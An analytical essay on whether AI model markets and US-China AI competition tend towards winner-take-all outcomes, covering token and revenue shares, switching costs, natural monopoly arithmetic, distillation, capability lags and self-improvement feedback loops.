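Open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Yet Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that open models stayed below 30% of tokens. In their weekly data, however, the share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August before returning to 25% in December. They suggest that benchmarks miss some of what customers value, or that customers distrust open models for reasons such as privacy and support. Either could explain, without any network effect, why people pay about ten times as much for closed models, since a firm that values Anthropic's support would value it just as much if it were the only customer.

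The 30% figure is now out of date, at least on OpenRouter. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) puts open models at 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributed to named models in one week in mid-2026. By late November, six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, according to *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026). Those six handled 111 trillion of the week's 210 trillion tokens, and the other three, all American, handled 19 trillion. A year earlier, the top nine had included one Chinese model.

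OpenRouter is an unusual place to measure loyalty, however. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that it accounts for just under 1% of the market, and developers who sign up for a service that makes switching easy are presumably the ones who want to switch. Yicai Global notes that OpenRouter's figures exclude the AI companies' own services, the big cloud platforms and consumer apps.

Token counts are also a poor guide to revenue, which is what the definition of a winner-take-all market refers to. Nagle and Yue found that closed models averaged 80% of tokens at six times the price of open ones. On those averages, closed models would have collected about 96% of the money. Vercel, which runs a similar gateway for software developers, shows the same gap. In June 2026, its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) recorded 29% of tokens going to open models but less than 4% of spending, while Anthropic took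 61% of spending on 32% of tokens. In July, Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* put open models at 36% of tokens and nearly 9% of spending, which is quick growth from a very small base. The market can therefore appear to be fragmenting when measured by tokens but concentrated when measured by spending.

### Do customers use several suppliers?

On Azure, the share of firms that multi-homed, meaning they used more than one model in a given month, rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% two years later. Most firms that used several models still relied on one for over 90% of their usage. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these firms were mostly experimenting, rather than assigning different models to different jobs.

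This is the best-known evidence that customers tend to stay with one supplier, but it is weaker than it seems. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure in those years came from OpenAI, so the figure mostly shows how firms divided their usage among one supplier's products. A firm that ran half its work on OpenAI's models through Azure and half on Claude through Amazon would appear in Microsoft's records to use only OpenAI's models. The figure also covers only a single month, so it doesn't rule out a firm putting 95% of its usage on one model in June and 95% on another in July.

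Other evidence suggests that larger users spread their work widely. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume workloads use more than 30 distinct models on average, and that customers of open models show no loyalty to particular laboratories. Vercel sells a service that routes work between models, so its customers aren't typical either. Harvard D3 cites a survey of individual users in which most respondents reported combining assistants such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Claude and Gemini. In *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta contrast this with the browser wars of the 1990s, when people defaulted to a single browser. They therefore consider a winner-take-all outcome less likely for AI.

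Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that switching friction was low overall, but that some groups of early users kept using a model far longer than people who arrived later. They attribute this to a good early fit between the model and the user's task. If they are right, a rival model that suited these users better could still win them over.

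### A falling concentration index

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones.

Du estimates that the concentration index for AI model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%. The combined share of the four largest firms fell from about 95% to 81%. Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action has become less urgent.

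Du had no transaction data and estimated the shares behind these figures from proxies. The datasets that the paper describes contain prices, training costs and technical details, but no sales. The result also depends heavily on OpenAI, whose 65% share contributes 4,225 of the original 4,558 points and whose later 34% share contributes 1,156. The estimated decline in its share therefore accounts for more than the entire fall in the index. If the proxy overstated OpenAI's early share or understated its later one, the estimated fall would be too steep. Du also calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated", using a cut-off of 2,500. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and the 2026 index is 2,086.

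The market can look far more concentrated when measured by spending. Anthropic's 61% share of June spending on Vercel's gateway would alone add 3,721 points to the concentration index. Demirer and colleagues found scores between 3,000 and 5,000 for many individual uses on OpenRouter, including programming and health, and nearly 8,000 for translation, but a much lower score for the platform as a whole. Different models lead in different uses, as would be expected if users' tastes vary widely. The direction of Du's trend is plausible, since OpenAI had few serious rivals in early 2023, but the exact figures are unreliable.

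### The revenue lead changes hands

By November 2026 the two largest sellers were close in revenue. Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, was $81 billion according to its filing for a stock market listing (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*). The commentator Parekh (2026), comparing the two companies in *AI*, puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion. The earlier rows in the table come from You and Bye (2026), *An update on AI's most important number*. OpenAI's first figure is the two companies' combined total minus Anthropic's revenue.

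| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | $9 billion | about $21 billion | 30% |
| August 2026 | $65 billion | over $40 billion | about 62% |
| November 2026 | $81 billion | about $70 billion | about 54% |

In the tipping model with a/t at 2, a firm with 30% falls to 10% and then to nothing. Anthropic instead doubled its share and then lost some of its lead. The model with a/t at 0.5 fits better because the smaller firm recovers, but with equal products that firm would not pass 50%, as Anthropic did. Something other than size moved the customers, most likely the quality of Anthropic's models for business use. Business customers pay more than individuals, and according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Anthropic had more of them than OpenAI in April.

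The table leaves out other companies in the market, notably Google. The market would still be winner-take-most if two firms had most of the revenue. Parekh values each of these two companies at a little over $1.2 trillion. Valuations this close could mean that investors expect both to survive, or that they think each has an even chance of taking the whole market.

Growth also makes the figures hard to interpret. When a market more than triples in eight months, a company can lose share while its revenue grows, and companies can expand without taking each other's customers. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all growing, but warns that this coexistence may not last once the market's growth slows and capital becomes scarcer.

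### Agents that are hard to replace

The case for lock-in has become stronger as companies have moved from chatbots to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with access to a company's files and software. Replacing a chatbot may take an employee a few minutes. Replacing an agent that writes and releases software would take longer, because the new agent would need permissions, connections to the company's testing systems and approval from its compliance department. Staff would also have to learn where it tends to fail.

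PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment analysis, argues that switching costs protect Anthropic. It credits Claude Code, the company's programming agent, with 54% of business spending on AI coding, and contends that the product is too deeply integrated into customers' systems for a change of model to displace it. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, but it considers switching costs durable. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes lists integration so deep that it would be "almost impossible to switch" as something Anthropic still has to achieve, so his comment is poor evidence that customers are already locked in.

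Anthropic's contracts, however, are evidence against customer lock-in. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company has committed to billions of dollars of computing power while its customers can leave at any time. The right to leave doesn't make switching easy, but Axios found businesses already considering cheaper models, and one chief executive called the risk of such switching "existential". Agents might also reduce switching costs, since rewriting software to work with a different supplier is the kind of work companies now give them.

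If PitchBook is right, switching costs would tend to preserve something like the present division of the market between Anthropic and OpenAI, so a single winner is still not the most likely result. To end up with nearly all the revenue, one firm would have to sign up most customers before they became locked in, and neither had done so by November.

### Who is choosing?

Applying the tipping formula to the United States and China requires deciding who the users are and what each gains when others make the same choice. For a weapon, that gain is usually negative, whereas tipping requires it to be positive. The atomic bomb was most useful to the United States while nobody else had one. A cyberweapon that exploits an unknown flaw in common software becomes less useful once other states have it, because each additional user makes it more likely that someone will find and fix the flaw.

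A military rival also doesn't depend on customers the way a company does. When a business moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI loses the revenue, and a company that loses enough customers closes. China's government can pay for an AI system with taxes and be its only customer for decades, even if every other country prefers the American one. The popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter doesn't strengthen China's army in the way that new subscribers improve a telephone network. Much of that usage comes from developers who want cheap text, and the models' military value would be the same if those developers all left.

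Countries choosing an alliance somewhat resemble users choosing a network. But the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that states free to choose tend to join the weaker side, because the stronger side threatens them. There are exceptions, as small states sometimes side with a powerful neighbour. Where Waltz is right, the network effect is negative, and a large lead drives potential members away.

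Allied interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to work together, is the closest real parallel. NATO aircraft, ships and air-defence units exchange positions and targets over a radio network called Link 16. Each new participant receives information from the others and adds information from its own sensors, which creates a direct network effect like the telephone's. Widely used fighters also have indirect network effects, because allies that buy them get access to more spare parts, training and compatible weapons. Military AI could have similar network effects if allied systems had to exchange data and plans in a common format.

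Network effects could tip the market for military AI within an alliance towards a single system. The market may tip more firmly than a commercial one would, because governments can forbid the use of rival systems alongside the chosen one. The United States removed Turkey, a NATO member, from its F-35 fighter programme in 2019 after Turkey accepted a Russian air-defence system. But the network effect ends at the edge of the alliance. American forces gain when an ally joins the Link 16 data network, and would be badly harmed if an enemy joined. If each side standardises on its own system, the result is two complete networks, as when NATO and the Warsaw Pact used different ammunition and equipment. This split is stable, and completing its own standardisation would not give either side the power to disarm the other.

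Sharing data can also create something like a network effect. Allies that pool sonar recordings could train a better system for detecting submarines than any of them could alone, and each new contributor with different waters or sensors would improve it for the rest. This could matter a great deal, given how much nuclear deterrence depends on hidden submarines. But the benefit depends on what the recordings contain, so ten allies that listen to the same stretch of ocean may add less than one with a microphone near the enemy's port. Each new member is also another place from which the data can leak, a risk that social networks rarely have to consider when they add a user. And a rival can respond by building submarines that are harder to detect, whereas competition doesn't make a messaging service worse at delivering messages.

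Switching costs apply even less well to states. Armed forces have them because they train for years on particular equipment and certify it slowly. These costs protect a supplier from its competitors but don't protect the army from its enemy, and they can leave the army stuck with an inferior system after a better one appears. If agents become as hard to replace as PitchBook expects, a defence ministry that chose the wrong laboratory could go to war with an outdated model.

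Furman thinks a lead in AI can matter to governments even though network effects are weak. He compares frontier models to cars that keep getting faster. Most drivers don't need to go 500 miles an hour, but a racing driver does. In cybersecurity and military espionage, he thinks the second-best model "just may not work". That advantage would come from how much better one system is than another when it is used, regardless of its share of the commercial market.

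## The cost of leading and the cost of following

Furman's racing driver would pay a great deal for a car that is only slightly faster. Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) uses this kind of customer to explain why a few performers earn far more than others who are nearly as good. The theory requires that buyers can't make up for low quality with quantity. Ten mediocre singers are no substitute for one outstanding singer, and patients would pay much more than 10% extra for a surgeon who saves 10% more lives. The theory also requires that a larger audience costs the seller little extra. A soprano makes a recording once, whether a thousand people buy it or a million. The most talented seller can then serve most of the market, so a small difference in talent produces a large difference in income.

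A trained AI model resembles the recording because a company can train it once and then run any number of copies, although each copy needs chips and electricity. Buyers can make up for a weaker model by running it more times on some jobs but not others. A programmer whose tests catch wrong answers can run a cheap model ten times and keep the attempt that works. Someone who wants advice on a merger has no such test, so ten poor opinions are of little use. Rosen's theory also doesn't imply that the same star stays on top. Audiences will switch to a better soprano if one comes along, so a small lead is easy to lose for the same reasons that it is lucrative.

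David Autor and four colleagues applied the idea to companies in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020). Using US census data from 1982 to 2012, they found that the largest firms' share of sales had grown in most industries, and that workers' share of income fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated. Workers' share fell mainly because sales moved to firms that already spent little of their income on wages. These firms also tended to be more productive, which suggests customers were getting better at finding the best supplier. But the superstar firms were far from taking the whole market. Even in retail, where the rise was especially large, the four biggest firms in a typical industry together had only about 30% of sales by 2012.

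### One supplier or two

Rosen's superstars win because customers prefer them. In a natural monopoly, one firm wins because it can serve the whole market more cheaply than two firms could. The usual cause is a large fixed cost, which a company pays once however much it sells. If F is the fixed cost, q is output and c is the cost of each extra unit, then

average cost = F/q + c

Suppose that training a model costs 10, each unit of use costs 0.05, and customers want 100 units in total. A single firm has an average cost of 10/100 + 0.05, or 0.15. If two firms each train a model and split the market equally, each has an average cost of 10/50 + 0.05, or 0.25. At a price of 0.20, a single firm would make a profit of 0.05 per unit, but two firms splitting the market would each lose 0.05 per unit.

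If the second firm copies the first firm's model for a tenth of F and has half the market, its average cost is 1/50 + 0.05, or 0.07, less than half the monopolist's.

| Arrangement | Average cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One firm serves everyone | 0.15 | 15 |
| Two firms each train a model | 0.25 each | 25 |
| A leader and a copier split the market | 0.25 and 0.07 | 16 |

A leader and a copier together spend slightly more than one firm would alone, so the market is still strictly a natural monopoly. But this doesn't protect the monopolist from competition, because customers care about the price they pay, not the industry's total costs. A copier has a lower average cost than a firm serving the entire market whenever the fraction of F it pays is smaller than the fraction of the market it serves. A copier that pays 10% of F needs just over 10% of the customers, while one that pays 60%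 needs more than 60%.

However, the leader has already spent its 10 and can't recover it, so it can respond by cutting its price to 0.06, which still covers its running costs but makes the copier lose money. At that price the leader earns almost nothing towards its next model, so cheap imitation threatens its next training run more than the model it already has.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has roughly the cost structure of a railway, because training a model is expensive and answering a question is cheap. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the important factor is the size of the fixed cost relative to demand. By their figures, OpenAI spent about $100 million to train GPT-4 and perhaps $1 billion on GPT-5. Running its models cost about $5 billion, and it expected revenue of more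 than $13 billion in 2025. In the example above, raising demand from 100 to 1,000 would lower the single firm's average cost to 0.06 and that of two equal firms to 0.07, so being the only firm would hardly matter.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that following is cheap. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, which came out 21 months after GPT-4 and performed far better. The $5 million excludes research and failed experiments, but so does the GPT-4 figure. Goldstein and Salib add that anyone can now train a similar model without repeating DeepSeek's research. Estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, imply a smaller saving, with V3 using about a sixth of the computation that GPT-4 did.

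Part of the saving comes from better methods. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by Epoch researchers that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a follower would still pay about 60% of the original cost after six months, and would wait 27 months for the cost to fall to a tenth. The estimate therefore isn't enough to support their claim that matching the best model is cheap after six months. In the example, a follower that pays 60% of F and serves half the market has an average cost of 0.17, which is still higher than the monopolist's.

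A follower only six months behind therefore has to save money in other ways. It can skip the leader's failed experiments, train on the leader's outputs, or settle for a slightly weaker model. Settling for a weaker model saves a lot because performance improves slowly with computing power. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020 that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is inversely proportional to computing power raised to the power of 0.05. On that estimate, a model trained with a tenth of the computing power has a loss only 12% higher. That 12% may still matter a great deal to customers, because a small difference in loss can determine whether a model finishes a task or gets stuck.

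The industry's history favours Goldstein and Salib's argument. In 2017 Google had more money and computers than any start-up, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It was the obvious candidate for a monopoly, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Goldstein and Salib describe one possible future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045 but keep only 1% of it as profit, because competition has driven prices down almost to running costs.

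Vipra and Korinek (2023) presented an older version of the opposing view in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, where they observed that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib consider such work out of date because it predates reasoning models and DeepSeek's success, but newer evidence can support the same conclusion.

The best case for it depends on which costs count as fixed. A company that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for researchers, experiments and data centres for every generation of models, however much it sells. Goldstein and Salib count only the training run, though they mention in a footnote that frontier companies operate at a significant loss, probably because they invest so much in research, development and growth. If OpenAI lost money on $13 billion of revenue with running costs of $5 billion, its other spending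 came to more than $8 billion. Not all of that is the cost of staying at the frontier, but F is probably several times larger than Goldstein and Salib assume.

Their case also depends on customers accepting a model that is a few months old. Vercel's spending figures suggest that many won't, because most of the money still goes to closed models. Followers also need access to the leader's models, since they can't train on a model's answers without it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws, and withheld the model from the public.

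*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes meaningful concentration among the companies that build models. It leaves open how much of the market "good enough" commodity AI will take. Fixed costs could well leave room for only two or three companies at the frontier. They seem less likely to leave room for only one, because Anthropic and OpenAI both have large revenues. The main threat to both is that fixed costs could keep growing as fast as revenue.

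### Four months from o1 to R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same general approach. OpenAI had said little about its methods and hid most of o1's reasoning from users. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the release still revealed the most important fact, which was that models gain new abilities when they can use more computing power on each answer. Researchers had long suspected this, but competitors didn't know whether it would work at scale until o1 was released. They could then concentrate on an approach they knew worked.

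Arbel and Tokson conclude that AI knowledge leaks easily, and that a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too. Many of the leaks are deliberate. OpenAI came to use the transformer because Google had published its design. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, which Meta had released for anyone to download, and Meta in turn reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques. They also think that OpenAI's o1 moved the competition away from computing power, on which the American lead had depended heavily, and towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate and not only follow.

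However, the four months DeepSeek took to reproduce the idea is close to the best a follower has managed, and Chinese companies took longer to match OpenAI's next model. By the time R1 appeared, OpenAI had already announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, puts R1 at 139 and o3 at 147. In later data from Epoch AI, DeepSeek's V3.2 came within a point of o3 in December 2025, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed it in January 2026, 13 months after OpenAI announced o3 and nine months after its release.

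### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. A company sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This gives the company worked solutions it didn't have to discover, but not the stronger model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the code and equipment that produced them.

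Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling its models on an industrial scale. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in normal use, so the accounts may have been hard to spot individually. The count indicates the scale of the companies' effort but doesn't measure how much their models improved. Arbel and Tokson also mention that DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT and reproduces GPT-4's jokes. This is weaker evidence of deliberate distillation, because ChatGPT's answers are all over the internet and a model can pick them up if its training data includes web pages.

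On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The technique is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use for building competing models.

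Graylin goes further and says that most or all laboratories distill their own models and one another's. He says American companies catch Chinese ones more easily than the reverse because closed models run on their owners' servers, where the owners can watch for suspicious use. A Chinese company that releases its model for download can't see who trains on it. The coding model that the American company behind Cursor presented as its own turned out to be a modified version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

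Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Graylin doubts that copying explains most of the progress, because researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and about half of the world's AI researchers grew up and studied there. His figures show that Chinese laboratories can make progress on their own, but they do not rule out extensive copying.

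tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask instead what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. If the homegrown part is large, China could catch up during an American slowdown. If it is small, Chinese progress would slow down too, because there would be less to copy. The gap could look the same today in both cases, and a follower that only copies can stay close behind for years without ever taking the lead.

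### How far behind are the followers?

Leads between American companies are short. In Epoch's data for April 2026, the best public models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored within about four points of one another. OpenAI's model came first, but its margin of error included Google's and Anthropic's scores. On November 9, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous high from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* for that week. By November 17, Epoch was reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Eight days is too short to copy a frontier model, so the two companies were developing similar models in parallel, which keeps leads short even if nothing leaks.

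The gap between the two countries is wider. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. For 2026, the closest substitute is Epoch's comparison of open and closed models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average gap for the year to May at four months, compared with Epoch's estimate of three months in October 2025. Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open model in that data, also outscored Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, so four months is a reasonable estimate for China as well.

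Such estimates depend on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that a follower's model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. Comparing it with the nearest leading model above it understates the lag, while comparing it with the nearest one below overstates it. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 at 150 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. It came out more than eight months after GPT-5 but only five months after Gemini 3 Pro. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend to each side's scores and compare the trends.

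A lag of only a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Epoch found that open models were four months behind on average, and eight points behind. It compares eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The four months presumably measure how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level, and the followers may need longer than that to reach the leaders' current level.

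Other reports from 2026 disagree about how large the gap is and whether it is growing or shrinking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, citing a report by Mozilla, gave the same four-month gap as Epoch. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot had matched an American model within 93 days. On a separate index, where Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 65, the same Moonshot model was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, so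 the American model it matched was no longer at the frontier.

All these comparisons depend on models that outsiders can test. If American companies keep more of their best work private than Chinese companies do, the real American lead is longer than it looks. But keeping a model private doesn't guarantee a lead. Graylin points to new cybersecurity benchmarks on which OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed as well as Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld.

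### What a thief can't download

Some technical leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson name two, in extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft, that count against their own argument. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips depend on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. Stealth aircraft have shapes and coatings that make them hard for radar to detect. Both technologies need expensive factories and a great deal of tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire through practice and can't fully write down.

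Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue more broadly in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become too complex to copy easily. In their view, followers used to have an advantage because they avoided the leader's research costs, and many scholars had assumed that they still did. Britain launched the revolutionary battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had comparable ships in service within about four years. A modern fighter has far more parts that must work together, and its software has grown from about 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of the 1950s to several million in the F-35. A country that steals the designs still needs suppliers who can make the parts and engineers who understand why each part is the way it is.

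Gilli and Gilli's main modern case is China's J-20 stealth fighter. Despite extensive espionage, China brought it into service about 12 years after the American F-22, at first with Russian engines. They doubted that it was as good as the F-22. China has since built the J-20 in large numbers, so complexity gave the United States a long but temporary lead.

An AI model is much easier to copy than a fighter plane. Its weights are a file, so a thief who copies the file has nothing to reverse-engineer. But the thief doesn't get the chips and electricity to run the model or the organisation that could train its successor. If Schmidt's leading company has a million AI programmers, a rival that steals the model but has a tenth of the chips can run only 100,000 of them. A rival that distills the model gets less, because it has to train its own version, which may be weaker.

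Arbel and Tokson suggest that policymakers may be right to look for a lasting lead in chip design, lithography, data centres and power generation. But China, the follower, may be ahead in some of the infrastructure and industry around AI models. According to Graylin, China builds more new electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined and accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations.

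Weapons that use AI are harder to copy than the models inside them. A system that hunts submarines needs sensors, ships and trained crews as well as a model, and if Gilli and Gilli are right, a rival could take many years to reproduce all of it. But a country six months ahead in AI models also has to build the ships and sensors, and its rival can use the time this takes to catch up in models or prepare a defence.

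### When the loser is a state

When a beaten company closes, its customers and engineers often go to its competitors, which makes the winner stronger. A leading state doesn't gain strength this way, because the army of a state it beats doesn't join its own.

A government that pays for a weapon with taxes can also accept a very high cost per unit. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, although its American ally already had thousands of nuclear weapons. In the cost example, a state that wants a single unit pays 10.05, 67 times the monopolist's average cost, and may still think the unit is worth the price. A high fixed cost can keep small countries out of the contest, but it doesn't force the second-largest competitor to leave. Governments can't spend without limit, though. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union was spending around 15% of its output on its military in the 1980s. This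 was a heavy burden on a weak economy, but the state could sustain the spending for far longer than investors would have funded it.

Public money keeps a follower in the contest, but it narrows the gap only if a lack of money is what holds the follower back. If a country's laboratories are short of chips, government funding for more researchers may not narrow the gap at all.

Theft shortens a lead because a stolen model immediately brings the thief up to the leader's level, at least in software. The leader continues to improve, so the thief then has to steal again or learn to build on the stolen model. Arbel and Tokson consider AI models easier targets than nuclear secrets because the models sit in networked, privately owned data centres, and they report at least one known theft of proprietary data from a major AI company. Companies can steal from one another too, but a court can make a company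 pay damages or stop selling the product, which it cannot do to a foreign intelligence service.

An alliance can shorten a rival's lead if the allies share chips, engineers or data. An ally that offers only protection makes the lead less dangerous without shortening it. Japan, for example, has no nuclear weapons and isn't trying to match China's, because it relies on the American promise to defend it.

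An existing arsenal limits the damage that the leader in AI can do, even though it doesn't shorten the lead. This is perhaps the largest difference between a beaten company and a beaten state. Customers can abandon an AI model within weeks when a better one comes out, but a nuclear missile from 1990 can still destroy a city unless the leader can use its AI models to find the missile before launch or stop it in flight.

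The evidence on copying also comes from companies, so it may not hold for states. AI companies reveal their advances partly because they have to sell products. OpenAI couldn't earn money from o1 without showing that it worked, and Anthropic can't serve customers without letting strangers query its models. A government laboratory could keep a breakthrough secret, and its rivals would have to steal it or discover it themselves. Lags of a few months between public models may therefore understate how long a secret military lead would last. For now, as CNAS stresses, commercial firms rather than government programmes are developing AI. A state that wants to keep its lead secret would therefore have to persuade those firms to give up the sales that fund their next models, or fund the models itself.

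## Feedback loops and self-improving AI

A lag of a few months matters more when the leader is improving quickly. Three feedback loops could make a leader improve faster because it is already ahead. In a data loop, a product with more users collects more data, which is used to improve the product. In a production loop, a company that has made more units can make the next one more cheaply. In a research loop, better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

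### Users and factories

Search engines are the usual example of a data loop. When people keep clicking on the fourth result instead of the first, the search engine can move it up. But each extra user adds less than the one before. In a simple statistical estimate, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. A smaller search engine can therefore do nearly as well on common searches and falls behind mainly on rare ones.

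AI companies can learn from their users too, for example by recording which of a programming agent's suggestions people keep. So far this hasn't protected OpenAI, the company with the most users, which Anthropic overtook in revenue in 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that most progress in AI methods is really progress in data. But much of that data comes from filtering web pages and building practice tasks for models, neither of which requires customers.

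The production loop was documented as early as 1936, when the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. At that rate, a firm that has built 1,000 planes needs 20% less labour per plane than a rival that has built 500. If each then builds another 1,000, the difference shrinks to about 9%, so a production lead fades unless the leader keeps building faster. A state can run this loop by placing large orders, as governments did with aircraft during the Second World War.

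### From Good to Anthropic's business plan

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the research loop in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues object to "unquestionably" because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. They credit the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s.

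AI companies now plan for something like Good's hypothetical machine. Anthropic applied to list its shares in October 2026 (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The company has a commercial motive for building the loop, but the loop is not a network effect because it does not depend on customers.

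The loop is still incomplete. Anthropic reports in *When AI Builds Itself* that its Claude models can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remain much worse at choosing goals. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, some observers see such partial automation as evidence that full automation is coming, while others consider it a "mundane extension" of existing software.

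### What a six-month lead is worth

A short equation separates these views:

dA/dt = kA^φ

Here A is capability and dA/dt is how fast it grows. The constant k covers everything held fixed, such as the number of chips and human researchers. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly today's capability affects the speed of improvement, after accounting for improvements getting harder to find. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones used an equation of this form for research in general.

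If φ is below 1, better AI may still help, but capability grows by a smaller percentage each month. If φ is exactly 1, capability grows by the same percentage every month. If φ is above 1, the percentage rises as capability grows, with no additional people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration".

Suppose a follower takes exactly the same path as the leader, six months later. The table shows the capability ratio, which is the leader's capability divided by the follower's at the same moment, where t is measured in months.

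| φ | Leader's capability | Ratio at month 12 | Month 18 | Month 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1 + t/6)² | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2^(t/4), doubling every four months | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t/24) | 1.5 | 2 | 7 |

In the bottom row, the leader's capability at month 23 is 24. The follower has the capability the leader had at month 17, about 3.4, so the ratio is 7. One month later the formula gives an infinite capability, which is impossible, so something must slow the leader down before then. In the top row, the ratio keeps falling towards 1.

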